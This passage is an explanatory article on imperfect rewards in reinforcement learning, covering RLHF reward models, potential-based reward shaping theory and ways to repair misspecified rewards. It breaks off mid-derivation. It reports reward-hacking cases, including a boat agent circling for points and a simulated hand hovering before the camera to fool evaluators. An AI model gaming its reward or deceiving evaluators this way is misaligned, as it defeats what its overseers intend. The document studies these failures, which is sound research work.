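# Imperfect task rewards, reward shaping and the correction of reward models learned from human feedback

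## Task rewards, human feedback and the ways each can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that follows each action. Traditionally, a programmer writes the rule that produces this number, which might be the score in a game, the distance a simulated robot has walked, or a pass or fail from a test of computer code. Developers can also have people judge samples of the agent's behaviour, train a second program (the reward model) to predict their judgements, and use the predictions as the agent's reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the current form of this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning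 large language models, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

Some training pipelines use both task rewards and rewards learned from human feedback. Each usually scores some outcomes correctly and others incorrectly, so errors in one can distort what the agent learns from the other, and each can in principle help correct the other.

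### States, policies and returns

Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a reward follows. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: a probability for each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The return of a run of behaviour, or trajectory, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

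return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected return under a particular reward, so changing the reward can change which policy is optimal.

Take a robot at a start state. It can finish, which pays 5 and ends the episode, or it can detour to a checkpoint, which pays 1. From the checkpoint it can only return to the start, which pays 0. Let γ be 0.9. A round trip takes two steps, so each further checkpoint payment counts 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as the one before, and looping forever earns

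1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

If the designer only wanted the robot to finish, and added the checkpoint reward to encourage progress, a reward function that matched this goal exactly would give 5 for finishing and 0 for the checkpoint.

| Behaviour | Return under the programmed reward | Return under the reward the designer meant |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 5 | 5 |
| One detour, then finish | 5.05 | 4.05 |
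| Two detours, then finish | 5.09 | 3.28 |
| Loop forever | 5.26 | 0 |

Looping beats finishing by a thin margin, and only if the checkpoint reward is above 0.95 or, with that reward at 1, if γ is above roughly 0.894. A designer who checked the rewards one at a time would probably find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how they add up over time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) traces many real failures to misjudged sums of this kind, and its example is also a racing agent that circles through checkpoints.

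That agent is based on a well-known one described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

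### True, task, proxy and learned rewards

The *true reward* expresses exactly what the people concerned want, and it is usually not available for training. The *task reward*, or environment reward, is the programmed reward. A *proxy reward* is anything that stands in for the true reward. Both the task reward and a *learned reward model*, which is a function fitted to human feedback, are proxies.

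Researchers differ on whether they treat the task reward as the true objective. The classical literature on reward shaping, which adds a bonus to speed up learning, does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that in this approach the agent trains on the task reward plus a bonus, but researchers judge it on the task reward alone. By that standard, the looping robot is a success. The paper also notes that in many practical tasks the available reward is only an imperfect proxy for the objective. Whether a method "works" can therefore depend on which reward the evaluator used.

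A *partially correct* reward assigns the right value to some outcomes and the wrong value to others. The robot's task reward correctly gives 5 for finishing but wrongly gives 1 for the checkpoint. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward error" for any disagreement between proxy and true reward, however small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply a stricter test, calling a reward misspecified if the policy that is optimal under it earns less true return than the best policy could. If the robot's reward gave 0.9 for the checkpoint, it would contain an error but would not be misspecified, since looping would earn 4.74 and the robot would finish. Because it gives 1, it is misspecified, and the true return drops from 5 to 0. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent scores well on a proxy and badly on the true reward.

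Rewards that look objective can also be only partially correct. Language-model developers call a reward a *verifiable reward* if a program computes it, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running unit tests on code. Shang and colleagues point out that answer checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that unit tests are inherently incomplete. *Specification gaming*, a review of such failures by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), includes a robotics example in which the reward differed only slightly from the goal. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

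### From feedback to a reward model

People can teach an agent in several ways, and the same signal supports more than one reading.

With *approval signals*, a trainer watches the agent and praises or scolds each action, or gives it a number. The number can be read as the action's value, meaning the return that would follow if the agent took this action and then behaved as the trainer wishes. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, attributes roughly this reading to TAMER, an early algorithm for learning from trainers. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) instead read approval as an *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than following the agent's current policy from that state.

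The two readings imply different feedback in the robot's case. Under the true reward, finishing has a value of 5 and a detour followed by finishing has a value of 4.05, so a trainer who reports values gives both actions high marks. A trainer who reports advantages gives finishing +5 while the robot is still looping. Once the robot finishes reliably, the same trainer gives finishing 0 and a detour −0.95. An algorithm that treats feedback as values would respond to the drop from +5 to 0 by lowering its estimate of how good finishing is.

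*Preference comparisons* require less of the evaluator, who sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, these were video clips of one or two seconds, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds to answer.

To give a *correction*, a person has to supply better behaviour, for instance by taking over a robot's arm. Casper and colleagues note that this takes relatively high effort and depends on the person's skill. The corrected behaviour may not be ideal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) assumes only that the person prefers the corrected motion to the original, so a correction becomes another comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also treats corrections as comparisons, but fits numerical ratings by squared error.

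Comparisons still have to become numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that assigns each item a hidden positive strength p and sets the chance that i beats j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard next step, which is to write each strength as the exponential of a score. With returns as the scores, the chance that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B becomes

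P(A preferred to B) = σ(return of A − return of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 for equal returns and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made, by minimising the loss

L = −Σ log σ(predicted return of preferred − predicted return of rejected)

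over all the comparisons collected. Statisticians would recognise it as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose an evaluator compares finishing at once with looping forever and picks finishing. The task reward gives finishing a return of 5 and looping a return of 5.26, so the predicted chance of that choice is σ(−0.26) = 0.43 and the loss is 0.83. If training lowers the checkpoint reward to 0.5, the loop's return falls to 2.63, the predicted chance rises to 0.91 and the loss drops to 0.09. But raising the reward for finishing to 7.63 and leaving the checkpoint reward alone would fit the comparison equally well, so the evaluator's choice shows that the gap between the two returns is wrong but not which reward caused the error.

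In their version of the recipe, Christiano and colleagues summed rewards over a clip without discounting. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that the evaluator answers at random, since people still make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

### How a learned reward goes wrong

Some errors arise because the loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the learned reward to an average of zero. But the constant can matter a great deal when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Adding 0.6 per step to the robot's *true* reward, for example, brings the total to 5.6 for finishing and 6.0 for looping. A reward model could agree with every equal-length comparison and still make looping optimal,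 though a comparison of whole trajectories would expose the problem.

Other errors come from the people giving feedback. An agent can learn to exploit what evaluators miss. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked like it was grasping it. Evaluators also disagree. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63 to 77 percent across three large language-model projects, counting agreement among evaluators and between evaluators and researchers. Comparisons also show which option people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. In an example from Casper and colleagues, people always rate action A as 1, while they rate action B as 10 in 40 percent of cases and as 0 in the rest, when they overlook its merit. People therefore prefer A in most comparisons, although B's average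 rating is 4.

A reward model can be wrong even when every label is correct, because many reward functions fit the same finite set of comparisons but differ on behaviour that no evaluator has seen. Training pushes the agent towards this unfamiliar behaviour wherever the model scores it highly. The usual check is to train an agent on the reward model and ask people to judge the result, but Casper and colleagues observe that this relies on the same human approval that produced the model. Evaluators will tend to repeat during testing the mistakes they made during training.

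### Two directions of repair

Because task rewards and rewards learned from human feedback are each partially correct, researchers have tried to use each to correct the other. The two approaches make opposite assumptions about which reward to trust.

In one approach, human feedback corrects a task reward. The true reward always equals the task reward plus some correction, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn that correction from preferences. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses a similar split for robots. For the looping robot, the correction is −1 for entering the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else, which is much less to learn than a whole reward. This approach assumes that the evaluators are right wherever they conflict with the task reward.

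The other direction uses domain knowledge to correct a learned reward, so it relies on the rule being right. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts explicit rules from preference data, measures what fraction of them a language model's answer satisfies, and adds that fraction to the learned score. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and ranks answers by a correctness check first, using the learned score only to order answers with the same result.

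*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on the environment reward plus a weight times a predicted human reward. The formula alone does not show which problem its designers meant to fix. Adding the human reward can improve a bad task reward or make a good one worse, depending on which signal is wrong and how large the weight is. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), where Φ is a fixed function of the state, and provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For the same reason, it cannot stop the robot looping. Any term that does stop it must be able to change which policy is optimal, so it could also make a worse policy optimal.

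### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs establish what must happen under stated assumptions, which tend to be narrow. Shang and colleagues, for example, analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, then run experiments to test whether the findings carry over to real language models.

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward and hides it from the learner, so they can measure directly whether a repair succeeded. The feedback is the weak point, because it usually comes from a program instead of a person. Metz and colleagues generated all six of their feedback types from known rewards and expert agents, added artificial noise, and called for studies with human subjects to find realistic values. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments both with paid contractors and with a synthetic judge that always chose the clip with the higher task reward.

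Only studies of people can show what human feedback means, but researchers cannot directly observe what those people truly value. Wang and Fitzgerald, who worked with 876 corrections from 120 people, therefore tested their learned values indirectly, by how well they predicted each person's goal and when that person would intervene.

Experiments on language models test the methods on the systems that developers care about most, but the true reward is again missing, so benchmark scores, themselves proxies, take its place. Developers' reports show which methods practitioners combined and what problems they had. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, kept instruction-following prompts out of its reward-model stage because the model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints. This is useful evidence of a learned reward's limits but weaker evidence about causes, since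 a recipe with many stages seldom isolates the effect of any one of them.

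## Theory: which reward bonuses leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave it a bonus for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because each lap earned the bonus on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

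Designers add such bonuses because an agent that starts out moving at random may never reach the goal, and if reward comes only there, it has nothing to learn from. Shaping rewards the agent earlier, but the bonuses can easily become more attractive than the goal. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), gives the example of a soccer robot with a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score.

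Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a short road. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives 1 in total, and an agent that repeats this for long enough will collect more than the reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes the problem, because going forward and back then gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

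### The potential-based bonus

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express any opinion about how promising the state is. Every move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus, who published it in 1975 as the "transformation method".

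To see why the rule works, add up the bonuses along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens with s₂, s₃ and every later state, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only the two ends remain:

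γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task runs forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. The bonuses then add −Φ(s₀) to the return of every trajectory from s₀. Since every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, and so does the best policy.

For example, suppose the robot from the previous section has a correct task reward, with 5 for finishing and 0 for the checkpoint, and the designer wants to encourage visits to the checkpoint during training. A plain bonus of 1 makes looping optimal. The designer could instead set the potential Φ to 10/9 (about 1.11) at the checkpoint and zero everywhere else.

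| Move | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Start to checkpoint | 1 | 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1 |
| Checkpoint to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1.11 = −1.11 |
| Start to finish | 0 | 0 |
| Whole lap, discounted | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1.11 = 0 |

The robot gets the same bonus on the way out, but a penalty on the way back now cancels it. Taking one detour and then finishing returns 4.05, while looping forever returns 0, as the designer intended. The bonuses cancel in the same way when the task reward is wrong, so they cannot correct it.

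### What happens to the value of each action

Klassen presents the proof in another form, which is useful for understanding how agents learn from the bonus. The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. If the agent acts optimally afterwards, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything that follows:

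Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and take it away again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, so the whole line is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and its solution is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it cannot change which action has the highest value. At the robot's checkpoint, the value of returning falls from 4.5 to 3.39. At the start, the values of finishing and detouring remain 5 and 4.05.

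The same shift applies to every policy, including bad ones, so a policy that falls 0.02 points short of the optimum in the shaped task falls short by the same amount in the original. This matters because training usually stops at a policy that is only nearly optimal. The shift also leaves advantages unchanged, because it changes every value in a state by the same amount.

The most informative potential is the optimal value of each state, V\*(s). For the robot, this is 5 at the start, 4.5 at the checkpoint and 0 at the end. The shaped reward is then 5 − 5 = 0 for finishing and 0.9 × 4.5 − 5 = −0.95 for detouring. Every optimal action earns exactly zero and every suboptimal action immediately earns a negative reward, so the agent doesn't have to wait for delayed rewards to learn which action was better.

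A designer who knew V\* would not need to train an agent, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate of it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues built one for a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80 percent of the time. They divided the number of squares left to the goal by 0.8, to allow for failed moves, and negated the result. They also tried half of that estimate. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags remained.

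### What the converse does and does not mean

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling by a positive factor "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). In Parr's version, every bonus that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in at least one task.

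A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless. With the checkpoint bonus of 0.9 from the previous section, for example, the robot still finishes. But if finishing were worth 4.5 instead of 5, looping, at 4.74, would become optimal. To use such a bonus safely, a designer must know enough about the task's rewards to check that it leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a potential-based bonus needs no such check.

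The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment moves from state to state. This is rather extreme, since the designer of a grid world knows that the agent cannot jump across it. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves the converse under a weaker assumption, which lets the designer know which moves are impossible, provided that wherever two different states can come next, different actions can lead to them. The robot meets this condition at the start, where one action finishes the task and another takes a detour. So even if the designer knows every move the robot can make, only potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged for every task reward defined on those moves.

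*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. This set can be larger than the set of changes that work for every task, but using the additional changes requires knowledge of the task.

### Episodes that end

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which disappears only if the task runs forever. If the task ends, the agent's actions can determine the final state and therefore the size of this term.

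Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the agent's shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the first end state, despite its task reward of 0, whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

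An earlier suggestion was to give no bonus on the final move. Grześ points out that this only shifts the problem back one step, since the states just before the end can have unequal potentials too. The solution is to treat the potential as zero wherever an episode stops. The last bonus then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. The same applies when a time limit ends an episode, even though the final state may keep its usual potential in other episodes.

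By this condition, the robot's plain checkpoint bonus is also harmful because it lacks a matching bonus for finishing. If Φ(start) = −5.26 and Φ(checkpoint) = −4.74, the formula gives a bonus of 1 on the way out and 0 on the way back, the same as the plain bonus. But because the potential is zero at the end, the formula also gives 5.26 for finishing. If the designer had added that bonus, looping would still earn 5.26 but finishing would earn 10.26, so the robot would finish.

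### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for instance as the agent's estimates improve or as a person's approval comes in. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is possible if the bonus uses the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The agent gains a state's potential as it stands on arrival and loses the same amount when it leaves, so the two terms cancel however much the potential changes in between. If both terms used the latest potential instead, the robot could gain 1 on reaching the checkpoint and, if Φ(checkpoint) then dropped to zero, lose nothing on leaving.

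Bahrpeyma lists several conditions for this result. Potentials must be bounded if the task runs forever, and if it ends, the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action. Many modern algorithms also store past moves and learn from them again later. If the software recalculates the arrival potential with newer information but keeps the old departure potential, the two no longer match and the proof does not apply. When the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or current policy, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged problem whose states include those quantities, so the original task may not keep its optimal policies.

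Under the theorem, the potential can come from any source. A language or vision model could score how promising each state looks, and as long as the bonus uses the scores in the paired form above, bad scores could slow training but could not change the best policy. A language model can also write the reward program itself. Bahrpeyma classes such a program as reward replacement if it stands in for the task reward. Invariance is then undefined, because training no longer uses the original reward. If the program's output is added to the task reward without the potential form, it carries the same risk as the bicycle bonus.

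### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects it after every move. The correction is a fraction α, the learning rate, of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential-based bonuses. The other receives none, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. He proved that if both go through the same experiences, they make identical corrections at every step.

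The robot's first moves show this. Suppose the first learner's table starts at zero and α is 0.5. When this learner moves to the checkpoint, it receives the bonus of 1, so its error is 1. The second learner receives nothing, but its value for the checkpoint starts at 1.11, so its error is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1. Both raise their estimate for detouring to 0.5. On the way back, the first learner's error is −1.11 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.66, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.11 = −0.66.

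The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. The learners therefore behave identically under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, such as picking the best action, picking the best action with occasional random ones (ε-greedy), or softmax. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to neural networks without qualification, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that it fails for potentials that change over time.

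Wiewiora concluded that with a small number of discrete states, one might as well set the starting estimates in the table directly and leave the rewards unchanged. He also warned that because a potential acts like a set of starting estimates, a bad one can make learning very slow even though the optimal policy stays the same. If the estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial.

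### Why a safe bonus can still fail in training

Müller and Kudenko worked out when the bonus helps at the beginning of training. Suppose every entry in the table starts at the same value, Q₀. After the first try of an action that does not end the episode, its estimate rises only if

shaped reward + γQ₀ > Q₀, or shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Ideally, moves towards higher potential pass this test and all other moves fail it. Whether this happens depends on the task reward and the starting value as well as the potential. If every move passes, the agent may settle on the first action it happens to try. If every move fails, it has to try all the alternatives before returning to a good action.

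Adding a constant to all non-terminal potentials can fix the mismatch. If the constant is b/(γ − 1), the reward for every move rises by b, except for moves that end the episode. Müller and Kudenko recommend setting b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the ordinary reward per step, so that the test no longer depends on Q₀ or that reward.

They tested this on a grid where the potential measured the distance to the goal, which made it a perfect guide. The only reward was 1 at the goal, and γ was 0.95. The table started at −1, 0 or 1, for which the matching values of b were −0.05, 0 and 0.05. For each starting value, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps. With the other values of b, performance did not improve at all. All the agents had the same optimal policy and the same perfect advice, but an error of 0.05 per step was enough to make the advice useless in that time.

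The correction can also cause problems. In a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per step and a table starting at zero, the matching b is 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Since the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, the agent gets an extra 20 for stopping anywhere, including at the time limit. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others got stuck moving back and forth around a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. The extra reward cancels out in the long run, but these agents did not reach that point.

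Multiplying the potential by a constant is a less flexible fix, because the whole potential is subtracted from the reward for the agent's last move. If the value table starts at zero, a state next to the robot's finish should have a potential below 5. Otherwise the reward for finishing, 5 − Φ(s), is not positive, and the first success doesn't raise the value of the finishing move above zero.

Discounting can also penalize progress. Suppose the agent moves from a state with potential 10 to a better state with potential 11. With γ at 0.9, the bonus is 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. Müller and Kudenko show that continuous potentials always give some bonuses the wrong sign. They used exponentially growing potentials, which reward smaller improvements correctly.

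With neural networks, whose estimates also change for states the agent has not visited, the results depended less on the offset but followed the same pattern. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, the agent receives a reward of −1 per step. It solved the task reliably only with offsets of b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step, offsets of zero or below beat training without shaping, while positive ones left performance close to zero.

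These difficulties may help explain why accounts of practice seem to disagree. Parr told students that after the 1999 paper everybody changed how they do shaping. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid robot, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler, direct bonuses that lack the guarantee, and most reports of faster learning with potentials came from grid worlds and other small problems.

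### Advice about actions

People often want to recommend an action, and a potential defined on states cannot express that directly. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials that depend on both state and action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. Telescoping still works, but each Q-value now falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. Suppose an adviser recommends finishing to the robot by setting Φ(start, finish) = 2 and everything else to zero. For a robot that otherwise finishes, the value of finishing drops from 5 to 3, while detouring stays at 4.05. An agent that picked the higher number would do the opposite of what the adviser recommended. It has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing.

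There is another problem with writing advice as potentials. If an expert recommends the same action in two neighbouring states and gives both a potential of 1, then without discounting the bonus for moving between them is 1 − 1 = 0, and the advice disappears. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to let experts write any bonus they liked, which we can call A, and have the agent find a suitable potential. While learning the task, their agent also learns a second table Φ by treating −A as a reward. Once this table has settled, it satisfies on average

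Φ(s, a) = −A + γΦ(s′, a′), and therefore γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A.

The potential-based bonus thus reproduces the expert's bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ starts at zero, there is nothing to add back, so the agent can choose the action with the highest Q-value. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. When an agent received this bonus directly, it got worse over 100 episodes, as it discovered it could collect bonuses without ever reaching the goal. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal and learned faster than one without advice.

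Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a mistake in the guarantee (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The amount to add back is the current potential Φₜ(s, a) rather than the initial one, and the current potential is not zero once learning has begun. The mistake also follows from the method working as intended. If the learned bonus equals A on average, an agent that adds nothing back is in effect training on the task reward plus A, which can change the optimal policy.

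The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not expose the mistake. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method failed to reach the optimal policy, even with more random exploration. Agents that added back the current potential did reach it. With good advice, however, these corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Good advice makes Φ increasingly negative for the recommended actions. The potential that the agent adds back is therefore more negative than the potentials that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages those actions.

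Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only, and learns Φ from the advice in a separate table. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The minus sign is there because Φ accumulates the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the advice no longer directly influences the agent's choices. PIES found the optimal policy in the small grid despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in the 20 × 20 grid and in Cart Pole.

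PIES leaves the best policy unchanged by switching the advice off, so the timing matters. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice, after trying several values for each. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good could not choose C in this way. The experiments therefore show that PIES can recover from bad advice, but give less evidence of how quickly it would do so with a schedule chosen in advance.

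### Bonuses that depend on the agent's actions

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. The test used random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus helps the agent find points but can also distract it from them.

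Methods based on potentials did badly. One of them gives the agent the exploration bonus during the episode and takes it all back at the end. Because a late penalty is heavily discounted, it has to be enormous to cancel early rewards. With γ at 0.99, for example, a penalty after 1,000 steps must be about 23,000 times as large as the discounted total it cancels. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Taking each bonus back one step later avoided these huge penalties, but agents still scored significantly lower than with the plain exploration bonus.

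Forbes and colleagues also adapted PIES, reducing the exploration bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. The agents did well at first, but their performance fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The game seems to require continued exploration, which PIES eventually stops rewarding.

ADOPS changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter the ranking of actions. The agent keeps separate estimates of future game points and future bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy in terms of points, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks worse again. If an action is at least as good in terms of points, but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. Unlike potential-based methods, ADOPS therefore allows the total bonus to depend on what the agent does.

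Forbes and colleagues prove that some bonuses of this kind preserve the optimal policies but have no potential-based form. This is compatible with the 1999 converse, which concerns bonuses chosen without knowledge of the task, whereas ADOPS uses estimates of how many points each action will earn. Its proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

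Early in training the estimates are poor, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a variant that starts with the unmodified exploration bonus and gradually phases in the adjustments. Over 20 runs per method, both versions scored significantly higher than PIES. The phased variant also scored higher than the unmodified exploration bonus (p = 0.038).

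## Theory: what happens when feedback is added to a wrong task reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy under the designer's original reward, so if that reward is wrong, the wrong policy stays optimal.

### Shaping cannot repair a reward

The robot's faulty task reward is 5 for finishing and 1 for entering the checkpoint, with γ at 0.9. Suppose the designer gives the checkpoint a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of zero. The reward is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for entering the checkpoint and −2 for going back. The −2 comes one step later and is discounted, so a lap is worth 2.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 1, as before, and looping is still worth more than finishing (5.26 against 5). A negative potential doesn't change this either. With a potential of −2, the reward is −0.8 for entering the checkpoint and 2 for going back, so a lap is again worth 1.

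A plain penalty of more than 0.05 for entering the checkpoint does repair the reward, because leaving doesn't cancel the penalty. The checkpoint then yields less than 0.95, and finishing becomes optimal.

Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function splits uniquely into a potential-based part and a remainder. Only the remainder can affect which policy is best, so a repair has to change it. The designer still has some choice about where to apply the repair. For example, subtracting 1 for entering the checkpoint has the same effect as subtracting 1.11 for leaving it, since the two penalties differ only by a potential-based bonus.

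When the task reward is wrong, a well-chosen potential can make the robot learn the wrong behaviour faster. Suppose the potential is each state's optimal value under the faulty reward, which is 5.26 at the start and 4.74 at the checkpoint. The shaped reward is then 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 − 5.26 = 0 for a detour and 5 − 5.26 = −0.26 for finishing, so the robot immediately gets a penalty for doing what the designer wanted.

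The same argument applies to learned rewards and human advice. If people rate how promising each state looks and the designer uses their ratings as a potential, even perfect ratings cannot improve a bad reward. In a short training run, the ratings might lead the robot to settle on finishing before it discovers the loop, but this depends on when training stops.

### Adding feedback with a weight

A designer who wants feedback to change the best policy can add the learned reward directly, multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose the feedback is perfect, so that the learned reward equals the true reward, with 5 for finishing and 0 for the checkpoint. The agent then maximises

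task return + λ × true return.

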